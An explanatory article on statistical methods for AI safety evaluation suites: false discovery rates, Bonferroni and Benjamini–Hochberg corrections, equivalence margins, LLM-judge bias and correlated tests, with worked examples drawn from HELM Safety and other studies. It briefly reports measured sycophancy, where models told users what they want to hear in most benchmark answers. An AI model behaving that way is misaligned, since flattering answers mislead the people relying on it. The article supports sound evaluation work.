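# Multiple testing and false discovery rates in AI safety evaluation suites

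## What is a false discovery rate, and what counts as a discovery in a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation suite is a collection of tests that check an AI model for harmful or unwanted behaviour. One test might count how often the model helps with a request for bomb-making instructions, and another how often it answers with a stereotype. Each test uses a limited sample of prompts, so an acceptable model may do badly on one by chance. This risk is small for a single test, but across dozens of tests a few chance failures are close to certain, and a list of all the failures will mix them with real flaws. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The false discovery rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, gives evaluators a way to limit the share of chance failures in that list.

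In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues presented the first version of a Stanford University suite that tested 24 language models on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) covering six categories of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination. The suite still uses the same five benchmarks but now covers more models, and the catalogue kept by Stanford's AIMS lab includes the answers of 81 models from version 1.17.0. According to the catalogue entries, the question sets range from 100 prompts in *SimpleSafetyTests* to 999 in *BBQ*, with *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team* in between. The lab marks all five as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched up near the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts most models of 2024 and 2025 between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, in force since June 1, 2026, the leaderboards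 stay online but receive no new evaluations.

HELM Safety averages each model's five benchmark results into one score. This mean is convenient for ranking, but it hides where a model fails. Kaiyom and colleagues also looked at individual benchmarks and found that GPT-4 Turbo models did poorly on the social-bias questions of BBQ, and Mixtral Instruct did poorly on the harmful requests of HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. Determining which of these failings are real requires a separate verdict for each model on each benchmark. With 81 models and five benchmarks, that makes 405 verdicts, each of which can be wrong.

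### Null hypotheses and chance findings

To reach such a verdict, an evaluator first chooses a null hypothesis, which is the claim that a test assumes is true unless the data provide enough evidence against it. In a safety suite, the null hypothesis might be that the model's rate of unsafe answers is within the agreed limit. The evaluator then collects the model's answers and computes a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true.

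Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and an agreed limit of 2% unsafe answers, and the model gives 7 unsafe answers. If its true rate were exactly 2%, it would give seven or more in about 0.4% of repetitions, so the p-value is about 0.004. An evaluator using the customary threshold of 0.05 would reject the null hypothesis. Statisticians call a rejected null hypothesis a discovery.

A discovery can be about any behaviour of a model, harmful or not. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) define each behaviour by a null hypothesis that the model doesn't show it. One of their examples is the null hypothesis that a model, asked to summarise a famous novel, writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. They also distinguish patterns from instances, and discoveries in the statistical sense are about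 patterns. A single transcript in which a model explains how to build a weapon is an instance, which proves that the model can do so but not that it does so at a rate above some limit.

At a threshold of 0.05, a test rejects a true null hypothesis up to 5% of the time, so the expected number of false discoveries grows with the number of tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 independent tests in which every null hypothesis is true, where about three false discoveries are expected (60 × 0.05). Ten such tests produce half a false discovery on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If every model in HELM Safety sat exactly on its limit, testing the 405 pairs of model and benchmark would produce about 20 false discoveries on average. Comparing all 81 models with one another on all five benchmarks would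 take 16,200 tests and produce an average of about 810 "significant" differences even if the models did not differ at all.

The older remedy limits the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of making at least one false discovery in a family of tests. A family is the set of tests that one error rate covers, and deciding which tests belong in it is hard. The simplest way to limit the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests and α is the tolerated error rate. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an α/m chance of being rejected, and there are at most m of them. The chance of rejecting at least one cannot exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most α.

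Shalizi (2024), in *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, is uncomfortable with this correction because it makes real effects harder to detect and because its notion of error is extreme, with one false discovery among sixteen thousand counting as a failure of the whole analysis. His example is brain imaging, where testing each small block of brain tissue easily leads to such numbers and wrongly including one or two blocks does little harm. Whether a safety suite resembles this case depends on how the list of discoveries is used. If a developer's engineers use it to decide what to investigate next, a false entry wastes a few days of their time. If a single entry can block a release or lead to an accusation in a newspaper, the stricter standard is easier to justify.

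The false discovery rate is the gentler standard. Let R be the number of discoveries and V the number of false ones among them. The false discovery proportion is V/R, and it counts as zero when there are no discoveries. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

If all the null hypotheses are true, every discovery is false, so the proportion of false discoveries is 1 whenever there is any discovery, and the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise, the FDR is at most as large as the FWER, so an evaluator who controls the FDR instead of the FWER can report more discoveries.

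### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on ten tests

Benjamini and Hochberg supplied a procedure (BH) together with the definition. It takes m p-values and a tolerated rate q.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with i·q/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this threshold.
4. Reject the null hypotheses that belong to the i smallest p-values.

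The running example is an invented suite of ten tests. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable, so each discovery is a flaw. Test 2 is the one with 7 unsafe answers out of 100. With q set at 0.05, the thresholds in the table rise in steps of 0.005.

| Test | p-value | BH threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
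| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | no |

The largest i that passes is 4, so BH gives four discoveries. Without correction there are five, because tests 1 to 5 have p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005 for every test, and only tests 1 and 2 meet it. Holm's procedure, a slightly less strict way to control the FWER, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. It also gives two discoveries.

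In step 3, the evaluator looks for the last p-value that passes, not the first that fails. If test 2's p-value had been 0.011, it would have missed its own threshold of 0.010, but BH would still have rejected its null hypothesis, because test 4 passes and BH also rejects the null hypothesis of every test listed above a passing one.

The verdict on one test also depends on the results of the others. Suppose test 1 had come out at 0.25 and the other nine had stayed as they were. The p-value of 0.004 would then rank first and pass its threshold of 0.005, but 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030 would miss their new thresholds of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. That leaves one discovery instead of four, although nothing about tests 3 and 4 has changed. In *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates*, a textbook chapter, Efron and Hastie list this among the questions a critic might fairly ask about the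 method: should a finding become more credible because other tests in the collection had small p-values? Their answer rests on the idea that the other results help to show how common real effects are in the collection. That is plausible for thousands of genes on one chip, but it needs an argument for ten safety tests of different kinds.

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, proves that the FDR of BH is exactly q·m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses, provided that the p-values of the true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other and of the rest. Correlated tests need separate treatment. Since m₀ is unknown in practice but cannot exceed m, the usual claim is just that the FDR is at most q.

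The gap between the two standards widens with the number of tests. In a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer, Efron and Hastie report 28 discoveries with BH and 7 with Holm's procedure, both at a tolerated rate of 0.1. They call 0.1 the typical choice for q. Using q = 0.1 on the ten-test suite would double every threshold and add test 5 to the list, so readers need to know q to interpret a count of discoveries.

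### The two directions of the null

All ten null hypotheses in the example are flaw-finding, meaning that each assumes the model is acceptable. An evaluator can instead assume that the model is unacceptable, for instance that its rate of unsafe answers is 2% or more. With this safety-claiming null, a discovery is a demonstration of safety. The choice of null determines whether the model is presumed acceptable. If there is too little data to reject either null, the evaluator has found no flaw but has not shown that the model is safe.

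Finding no evidence of a flaw is different from showing that a model is safe. If the model answers all 100 harmful requests safely, there is no evidence of a flaw. But a model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 2% would produce the same record with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis that the rate is at least 2% at the 0.05 level. Rejecting it would take 149 prompts without one unsafe answer.

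The same calculation applies to the tests at the bottom of the table. If the limit stays the same, the p-value for the safety-claiming null is at least 1 minus the p-value for the flaw-finding null. For test 10, the most reassuring of the ten, it is at least 0.17. So the suite has found four flaws at an FDR of 5%, left six tests inconclusive, and not demonstrated safety on any test. Kaiyom and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of HELM Safety, which "is not able to designate models as safe" because its five benchmarks leave many risks untested. That limitation would remain even if every safety-claiming null were rejected.

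Many safety claims are comparisons, such as that a new version of a model is no less safe than the old one, or that a compressed copy behaves like the original. Testing these claims requires a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before the data are seen, as regulators also require in drug trials. Non-inferiority means that the new model may be worse, but by less than the margin. Equivalence means that the difference is smaller than the margin in either direction. The same paper advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would have serious consequences, which would apply to most of what a safety suite measures.

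The standard test for equivalence uses two one-sided tests. Given a margin m, the evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the difference is m or more and the null hypothesis that it is −m or less, and claims equivalence only if both are rejected. At a significance level of 0.05, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends the 95% interval, which makes the check stricter. For non-inferiority, only the lower end of the interval must be above −m.

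Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied this to safety benchmarks. He tested whether six models keep their safety scores when they work inside a scaffold, the software that turns a chat model into an agent. Before collecting 60,112 scored answers, he registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. With one scaffold, ReAct, the pooled score fell by 0.8 points, a drop that was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent to zero under that margin. On a set of factual questions, switching from multiple choice to open answers moved the score by 1.0 point. This change was not significant, but he could not establish equivalence either, so the result does not show that the format made no difference.

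Equivalence to a baseline also doesn't establish safety, because the baseline itself may be unsafe. On the same study's benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), models prompted directly gave non-sycophantic answers only 33.8% of the time. A scaffold that matched this rate would be equivalent to the baseline but still perform badly. To claim that a system is safe, rather than unchanged, the evaluator needs an absolute limit or a reference model that is acceptable on independent grounds.

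Such claims are expensive. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many questions an equivalence test needs when two models answer the same questions:

n = (2.49 · √d / m)²

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, m is the margin, and the constant 2.49 is for a level of 0.05 and an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero. Singh collected public records of 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, in which the median d is 12%. At that median, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. If safety answers changed at a similar rate, the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests could support a margin of about 8.6 points, and the 999 questions of BBQ could support one of about 2.7 points. The rate for safety answers may differ, however, because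 Singh's records come from tests of ability.

The margin has to be set before the results are known, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to fit them. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support, so readers can compare it with their own tolerance. This removes the temptation to pick a flattering number, but someone must still decide what is tolerable before the result can count as a demonstration of safety.

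BH works whether the null hypothesis is that a model is acceptable or that it is unacceptable, but the choice changes what a false discovery means. In the first case an acceptable model is flagged as flawed, and in the second an unacceptable model is cleared as safe. Few people would tolerate a 5% false discovery rate as readily in the second case as in the first.

### What an FDR of 5% leaves open

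Suppose we later learned that the model has real flaws on tests 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 and is acceptable on the other five. The three rules would then have performed as follows.

| Rule | Discoveries | False discoveries | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| BH at 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Wang's formula gives BH an FDR of 2.5% when five of the ten null hypotheses are true, yet one of the four discoveries in the list is false, a share of 25%. The two figures are consistent because the FDR is an average over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation, while the list is the outcome of one. The error share in a list of four discoveries can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so it can't be 5%. Efron and Hastie note that the proportion in a given list is unobservable and that only its expectation can be controlled.

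The proportion of false discoveries can also vary widely around its average. If all ten null hypotheses are true, BH at 0.05 yields no discoveries in 95% of repetitions and an entirely false list in the other 5%, which satisfies the guarantee exactly. The guarantee is therefore more reassuring for an organisation that runs hundreds of suites a year, because its errors will average out, than for a developer who evaluates one model once.

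The false discovery rate also doesn't identify which discoveries are false. Tests 1 and 4 both count as discoveries at an FDR of 5%, although test 1's p-value of 0.001 is far stronger evidence than test 4's 0.019, and test 4 is the false discovery in the example. The 5% applies to the whole list, so it would be wrong for a journalist or competitor to quote test 4 alone "at a false discovery rate of 5%".

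Controlling the FDR does not limit how many flaws an evaluator misses. An evaluator who never rejects anything has an FDR of zero but misses every flaw. The chance of missing a flaw depends on its size, the number of prompts and the strictness of the threshold. In the earlier test with 100 prompts and a limit of 2%, an evaluator using the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 needs at least 6 unsafe answers to reject. If the model's true rate is 5%, the evaluator will miss the flaw in 62% of repetitions. At Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005, the evaluator needs at least 7 unsafe answers and will miss the flaw in 77% of repetitions. The miss rate under BH lies between the two and depends on the other nine results.

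Madras and colleagues measured this trade-off on real models, using language models to search for behaviours in other models. Without correction, the searches had FDRs between 0.4 and 0.95, so in the worst cases nearly all the reported behaviours were false discoveries. A procedure related to BH reduced the FDR to around the target of 0.1, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Part of that loss comes from the design, which reserves half of the queries for testing the behaviours found with the first half.

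In safety work, missing a real flaw is often worse than a false discovery. Collecting more data makes a miss less likely, and no choice of q can substitute for it. In the example, using 200 prompts instead of 100 would raise the chance of catching the 5% model at the uncorrected threshold from 38% to 79%.

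## Are the p-values sound, and what if the tests are correlated?

BH compares p-values with thresholds but doesn't check whether the p-values are right. Its guarantee assumes that each one is valid, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. Wang's proof shows that if the p-values of true nulls fall below the thresholds up to twice as often as they should, the bound on the FDR doubles, so 5% becomes 10%. If they fall below the thresholds less often than they should, the guarantee still holds, but the evaluator misses more flaws.

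### Small samples and repeated runs

Exact tests on yes/no outcomes are conservative. In the test with 100 prompts and a limit of 2%, a model exactly at the limit gives five or more unsafe answers in 5.1% of repetitions, just above the 0.05 threshold. The test therefore requires six. A model at the limit gives six or more in only 1.5% of repetitions, less than a third of the error rate the evaluator was willing to accept.

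A common way to recover some of this loss is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested it in simulated comparisons of two models on the same questions. With 100 questions and no real difference between the models, the ordinary version of McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, reported a difference 1.8% of the time, and the mid-p version did so 3.2% of the time. Over all sample sizes, the mid-p version detected 33% of real differences and the ordinary version detected 28%. The mid-p version's false positive rate reached 7.7% in the worst scenario, although some of that may be noise because each scenario was repeated only 300 times.

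The bootstrap can understate uncertainty and make an unsafe model look safe. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed answers many times. In Arawjo's simulations of a single pass rate, the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. This happens because resamples contain only answers already observed. For example, a model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 2% gives 15 safe answers in a row 74% of the time. Every resample of those answers is also entirely safe, so the interval for the unsafe-answer rate shrinks to a single point at zero. An evaluator who treated that result as demonstrating safety would be relying on 15 safe answers, when a valid test needs 149. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, contained the true rate about 95% of the time at both sample sizes.

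Repeated runs cause a different problem. Suppose the 100 answers in test 2 came from 20 prompts asked five times each. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so these 100 answers carry less information than answers to 100 different prompts would. The usual adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (r − 1)·c, where r is the number of runs per prompt and c is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Arawjo measured a median within-item correlation of about 0.75 on real benchmarks. If that figure applied here, the divisor would be 4, and the 100 answers would carry about as much information as answers to 25 different prompts.

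Seven unsafe answers out of 100 would then count about as much as two out of 25, and the p-value would rise from 0.004 to about 0.09. BH would then make one discovery in the ten-test suite instead of four. Tests 3 and 4 had passed only because test 2's p-value was low, so all three drop out. The adjustment matters if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about prompts of this kind in general. If the claim is only about those 20 prompts, the repeated answers can count in full. Prompts written from a common template need a similar adjustment.

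### Errors of a shared judge

Many suites use a language model to judge which answers are unsafe. Suppose the judge catches every unsafe answer but also marks 3% of the safe ones as unsafe. A model exactly at the 2% limit will then appear to give unsafe answers about 5% of the time. With 100 prompts, a test at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005 would still flag it 23% of the time. If all ten tests in the suite used this judge and the model sat at the limit on each, the chance of at least one false discovery would be above 90% instead of the intended 5%. More data makes this worse. With 1,000 prompts, a single uncorrected test would flag the model more than 99% of the time.

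If rejecting the null hypothesis supports a claim that the model is safe, the dangerous error is for the judge to miss unsafe answers. Suppose it misses half of them. A model that gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts then has a 22% chance of having none flagged in 149 prompts, but the evaluator believes the chance is below 5%.

Arawjo gives an example with real data, though the subject is essay marking. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average grade showed "substantial agreement" with human raters (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Tests on the models' grades showed significant differences between three of the six pairs of topics, even after Holm's correction. The human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated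 another by 0.06. Holm's correction could not help because it limits chance findings, and these errors would recur with every new sample.

High agreement between judge and humans also does little to prevent false positives. In simulations with yes/no grades, one judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced them about 37% of the time. On five-point scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small bias is easier to detect when there is less random error.

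As a remedy, Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. The judge grades every answer, and humans grade a random sample of them. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error, subtracts that error from the judge's result, and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. On the essays, the corrected test found no difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of human grades, the corrected test gave a significant overall result in 5% of them, as it should.

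The paper advises at least 30 human labels per condition, which is probably too few for rare safety failures. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers has a 40% chance of making no mistakes on 30 of them. The correction would then treat the judge as perfect and change nothing. Arawjo acknowledges this weakness and suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, to keep the interval from becoming too narrow, but only more labels can reveal the judge's bias.

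### What correction costs

Arawjo also measured how often real differences remain significant after correction. The simulations compared every pair in a group of 3, 5, 10 or 20 models on 15 to 1,000 shared items. Scores were yes/no, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5, and each combination of settings ran 500 times. Another simulation used real yes/no results from groups of three or five models and samples of 10 to 100 items. The table gives the share of repetitions with any false discovery when all models were equally good, and the share in which the best model differed significantly from every other when real differences existed.

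| Data | Any false discovery: BH | Holm | Bonferroni | Best model found: BH | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 26.0% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| Continuous | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 45.5% | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Ratings | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 44.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Real yes/no | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 15.3% | 13.4% | 12.0% |

BH found the best model more often in every row, and its error rate stayed below 5%. But the error columns cover only the case in which all null hypotheses are true, where the FDR and the FWER are the same. They don't measure how often BH makes a false discovery when some differences are real, and in that case BH does not control the FWER. Arawjo therefore lists BH "for reference only" and recommends two methods that control the FWER.

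Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for 30 or more items. It resamples the data to estimate how strongly the comparisons are correlated, and corrects less when the correlation is stronger. For fewer than 30 items, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's that uses logical links between comparisons (if models A and B differ, they can't both equal C). Arawjo also prefers Shaffer's procedure whenever any model has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. This would cover many safety tests, since a model at a 2% limit gives about two unsafe answers in 100. Ten separate tests of one model have no such logical links, so Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's and yields two discoveries in the running example.

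The cost can also be expressed as a number of questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four ability benchmarks, which makes 40 pairs. To detect a gap δ between two models that answer the same questions, an evaluator needs

N = ((z₁ + z₂) · σ / δ)²

questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The value z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.960 for a two-sided test at 0.05. The value z₂ depends on the chance of success and is 0.842 for 80%. Bonferroni's correction for 40 tests raises z₁ to 3.227, which multiplies the required number of questions by about 2.11. For the ten one-sided tests of the running example, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.9.

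Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than this formula requires for a gap of that size. Without correction, 11 of the 40 gaps are unresolved, including all seven gaps of 2 points or less. Bonferroni's correction raises the total to 14. With BH, every gap above 5 points remains significant.

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, two of the models differ by 0.46 points. This gap is significant under one standard test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054). Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 20,000 questions for a single comparison and about 43,000 with Bonferroni's correction. These figures are uncertain because they depend on the observed gap. When Kotawala resampled the questions, only four of the seven small gaps were clearly unresolved. But detecting a gap of 1.9 points on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge,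 would take 3,375 questions even without correction, and the largest question set in HELM Safety has 999.

### When BH tolerates correlation

Wang's exact formula for the FDR requires the p-values of true nulls to be independent. For a suite that tests one model, whether they are depends on how the evaluator collects the data. If the evaluator tests one fixed model on fraud and violence with separate prompts, the sampling error in one test is unrelated to the sampling error in the other, so the p-values are independent. Models that help with fraud may also tend to help with violence, but that correlation is across models and doesn't affect the p-values for a single model. The p-values become correlated when tests share a source of randomness, for instance when the evaluator scores the same answers for several kinds of harm.

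BH also works under a condition weaker than independence, called positive regression dependence. When the p-value of a true null is higher, the other p-values must not tend to be lower. The formal condition concerns events that stay true when p-values rise, such as "at least three p-values exceed 0.1". For each true null, the probability of any such event, given that the null's own p-value is at most x, must not fall as x rises. Wang proves that the FDR of BH is then at most q·m₀/m, the same bound as under independence. Since nobody knows which nulls are true, an evaluator has to argue that the condition holds for every test.

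The condition is plausible when the shared element moves all results in the same direction. If one batch of answers is unusually bad, every harm scored on it will look worse. The condition is less plausible for tests whose results tend to move in opposite directions, such as harmful compliance (helping with dangerous requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Suppose both tests use the same random sample of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A sample that happens to encourage refusal will reduce harmful compliance and increase over-refusal, so a low p-value on one test tends to come with a high one on the other. Comparisons between models can also violate the condition. A lucky result for model B narrows A's lead over B and widens B's lead over C.

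When the condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but the FDR may still stay within its target. With two tests, both nulls true and q = 0.05, BH makes a discovery if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. If one p-value is always 1 minus the other, they can never both be at most 0.05, so the chance of a false discovery is 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, the same as under independence. More generally, if both p-values fall below 0.05 no more often than they would under independence, which is 0.25% of the time, the FDR cannot exceed 5.25%.

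The worst-case false discovery rate for two tests is 7.5%, and it requires an odd pattern in which the p-values are never both below 0.025, but whenever one falls between 0.025 and 0.05, the other does too. There is no obvious reason for tests of harmful compliance and over-refusal to follow this pattern. A pair of opposed tests is therefore a weak reason to abandon BH, though this calculation doesn't establish whether the same is true for larger suites with both positive and negative correlations.

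### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

An evaluator who can't defend any assumption about dependence can use the correction that Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2001. It divides every BH threshold by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. This factor is 1.5 for two tests, which matches the worst case of 7.5% above, and about 2.93 for ten tests.

| Test | p-value | BH threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
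|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | 0.005 |

Only test 1 passes, and none of the remaining five tests comes close, so the number of discoveries falls from four to one. Bonferroni gives two. It is also valid under any dependence between the tests, and it keeps the FDR at or below 5% because the FDR never exceeds the FWER. With ten tests, the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are higher than Bonferroni's only from the third-smallest p-value onwards. For the 405 verdicts of HELM Safety, the factor is about 6.6, so the thresholds are higher only from the seventh onwards.

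Bonferroni or Holm is the better choice for a small suite in which the evaluator expects few discoveries, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction makes sense for a large suite in which they expect many. The evaluator has to choose before seeing the p-values, since picking whichever method gives the longer list of discoveries would void both guarantees. E-values, a different measure of evidence, allow a version of BH that needs no correction for correlated tests.

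### The same average with very different lists

The bound on the FDR still holds under positive correlation, but the correlation changes how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model has five flaws so obvious that their p-values are practically zero, and is exactly at the limit on five other tests. BH at 0.05 has an FDR of 2.5% whether the p-values of those other five tests are independent or perfectly correlated (always equal to each other).

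| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the list contains a false discovery | 14% | 5% |
| False entries in such a list | usually 1 of 6 | always 5 of 10 |

With perfect correlation, 19 lists out of 20 contain no errors and the other one is half wrong.

Adding more tests doesn't solve this. Finner, Dickhaus and Roters (2007), in *Dependency and false discovery rate*, studied BH as the number of tests grows without limit and all test results share a random component. The usual bound on the FDR holds for normally distributed results with equal positive correlation, but the value of the shared component determines whether BH rejects only false nulls or many true ones as well. In some cases, a slight change in that value makes a small proportion of rejections much larger. If the tests were independent, the share of errors would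 settle near its average as the suite grew.

Errors average out across an organisation's many suites only if the suites' random errors are independent. If every suite reuses the same random sample of system prompts, the suites share the error from that sample, and the organisation may get only half-wrong lists or none at all that are half wrong.

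## What does exchangeability mean here, and what depends on it?

A set of items is exchangeable if relabelling them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Exchangeable items need not be independent. If an evaluator draws 100 prompts from a bank of 1,000 without replacement, each draw affects what can come next, but every order of the same 100 prompts is equally likely.

Exchangeability can matter in two places in a safety suite. Within a test, some p-values are valid only if the observations, such as two models' answers to the same prompt, are exchangeable. Across tests, the hypotheses are exchangeable if, before anyone sees the results, there is no reason to think one test is more likely than another to yield a real finding. BH needs valid p-values but not exchangeable hypotheses. Exchangeability across hypotheses matters for judging how likely one particular discovery is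 to be false.

### Swapping labels within a test

Suppose two models answer the same prompts and differ on eight, with model B giving the unsafe answer each time. The null hypothesis is that the models behave alike, so swapping the labels A and B on any prompt leaves the distribution of results unchanged. A swap reverses the sign of the difference on that prompt. The eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns, all equally likely under the null hypothesis, and only one has every difference counting against B. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/256, or about 0.004. Prompts on which the models agree don't affect the p-value, because reversing a difference of zero changes nothing. For yes/no results, this sign-flip test is the exact version of McNemar's test.

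The 256 patterns are equally likely only if the labels on each prompt can be swapped independently. Suppose instead that the eight prompts come from two templates, each filled in with four different substances. If a template's wording makes model B fail on one prompt, it will probably do so on all four. The evaluator can then justify swapping labels only for a whole template at a time, which leaves 2² = 4 patterns and a smallest possible p-value of 1/4. Since BH never rejects a null hypothesis with a p-value above q, this test can't produce a discovery at q = 0.05.

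Writing more prompts from the same two templates doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value. With five templates that minimum is 1/32, or 0.031, and it takes eight to get below 0.005, the lowest BH threshold in the ten-test suite. Flipping whole templates is a stricter correction than dividing the sample size by a factor based on the measured correlation, but it works for any correlation within a template.

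The evaluator has to decide which units are exchangeable. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide evaluation data into scenarios, instances and repeated samples, which lets them separate the randomness of a model's execution from differences between tasks. Samples of one instance may be exchangeable with each other but not with samples of another instance. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of computing uncertainty and finds that ignoring this structure biases the estimates, which may make models appear to differ when they don't.

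Even with the right units, a sign-flip test assumes more than equal averages. Suppose model B is slightly safer than A on nine templates out of ten and much less safe on the tenth, so that their average rates of unsafe answers are equal. A random sample of five templates has a 59% chance of including none on which B is much less safe. All five differences would then favour B, and the test would find A less safe with a p-value of 0.031. The test would be right that the models behave differently, but an evaluator who concluded that A is less safe on average would be wrong. This matters for safety because rare, severe failures produce this kind of lopsided difference.

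### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value tests whether a new item belongs with a reference set. Suppose reviewers have judged 199 transcripts harmless, and a program scores every transcript for suspiciousness. The p-value of a new transcript is

p = (1 + number of reference transcripts with at least as high a score) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the reference set. If the new transcript is exchangeable with the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1/200, or 0.005. The scores can have any distribution. A poor scoring program makes the test less likely to catch harmful transcripts but doesn't make the p-value invalid.

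The size of the reference set limits the strength of the evidence. With 99 reference transcripts, no p-value can be below 0.01. If the evaluator compares several new transcripts with the same reference set, an unusually mild set makes all of them look more suspicious. Sharing the set therefore makes their p-values positively correlated, but BH still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of correlation.

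Exchangeability fails if the new transcripts differ from the reference set in some harmless respect that affects the score. If the reference transcripts are short chats, the new ones are long agent sessions, and the score rises with length, harmless sessions will get p-values that are too small. A low p-value then shows only that the session is unlike the reference set. One fix is to keep a separate reference set for long sessions, which restores the guarantee but requires more reviewed transcripts.

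### Why BH does not need exchangeable hypotheses

A short proof that BH controls the FDR considers one test at a time. Take a test whose null hypothesis is true, hold the other p-values fixed, and let k be the number of discoveries BH would make if this test's p-value were zero.

1. BH rejects this null hypothesis exactly when its p-value is at most k·q/m, and the list then has k discoveries.
2. If the p-value is independent of the others and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability k·q/m.
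3. When it happens, the test makes up 1/k of the list.
4. Its expected contribution to the false discovery proportion is therefore (k·q/m) × (1/k) = q/m.

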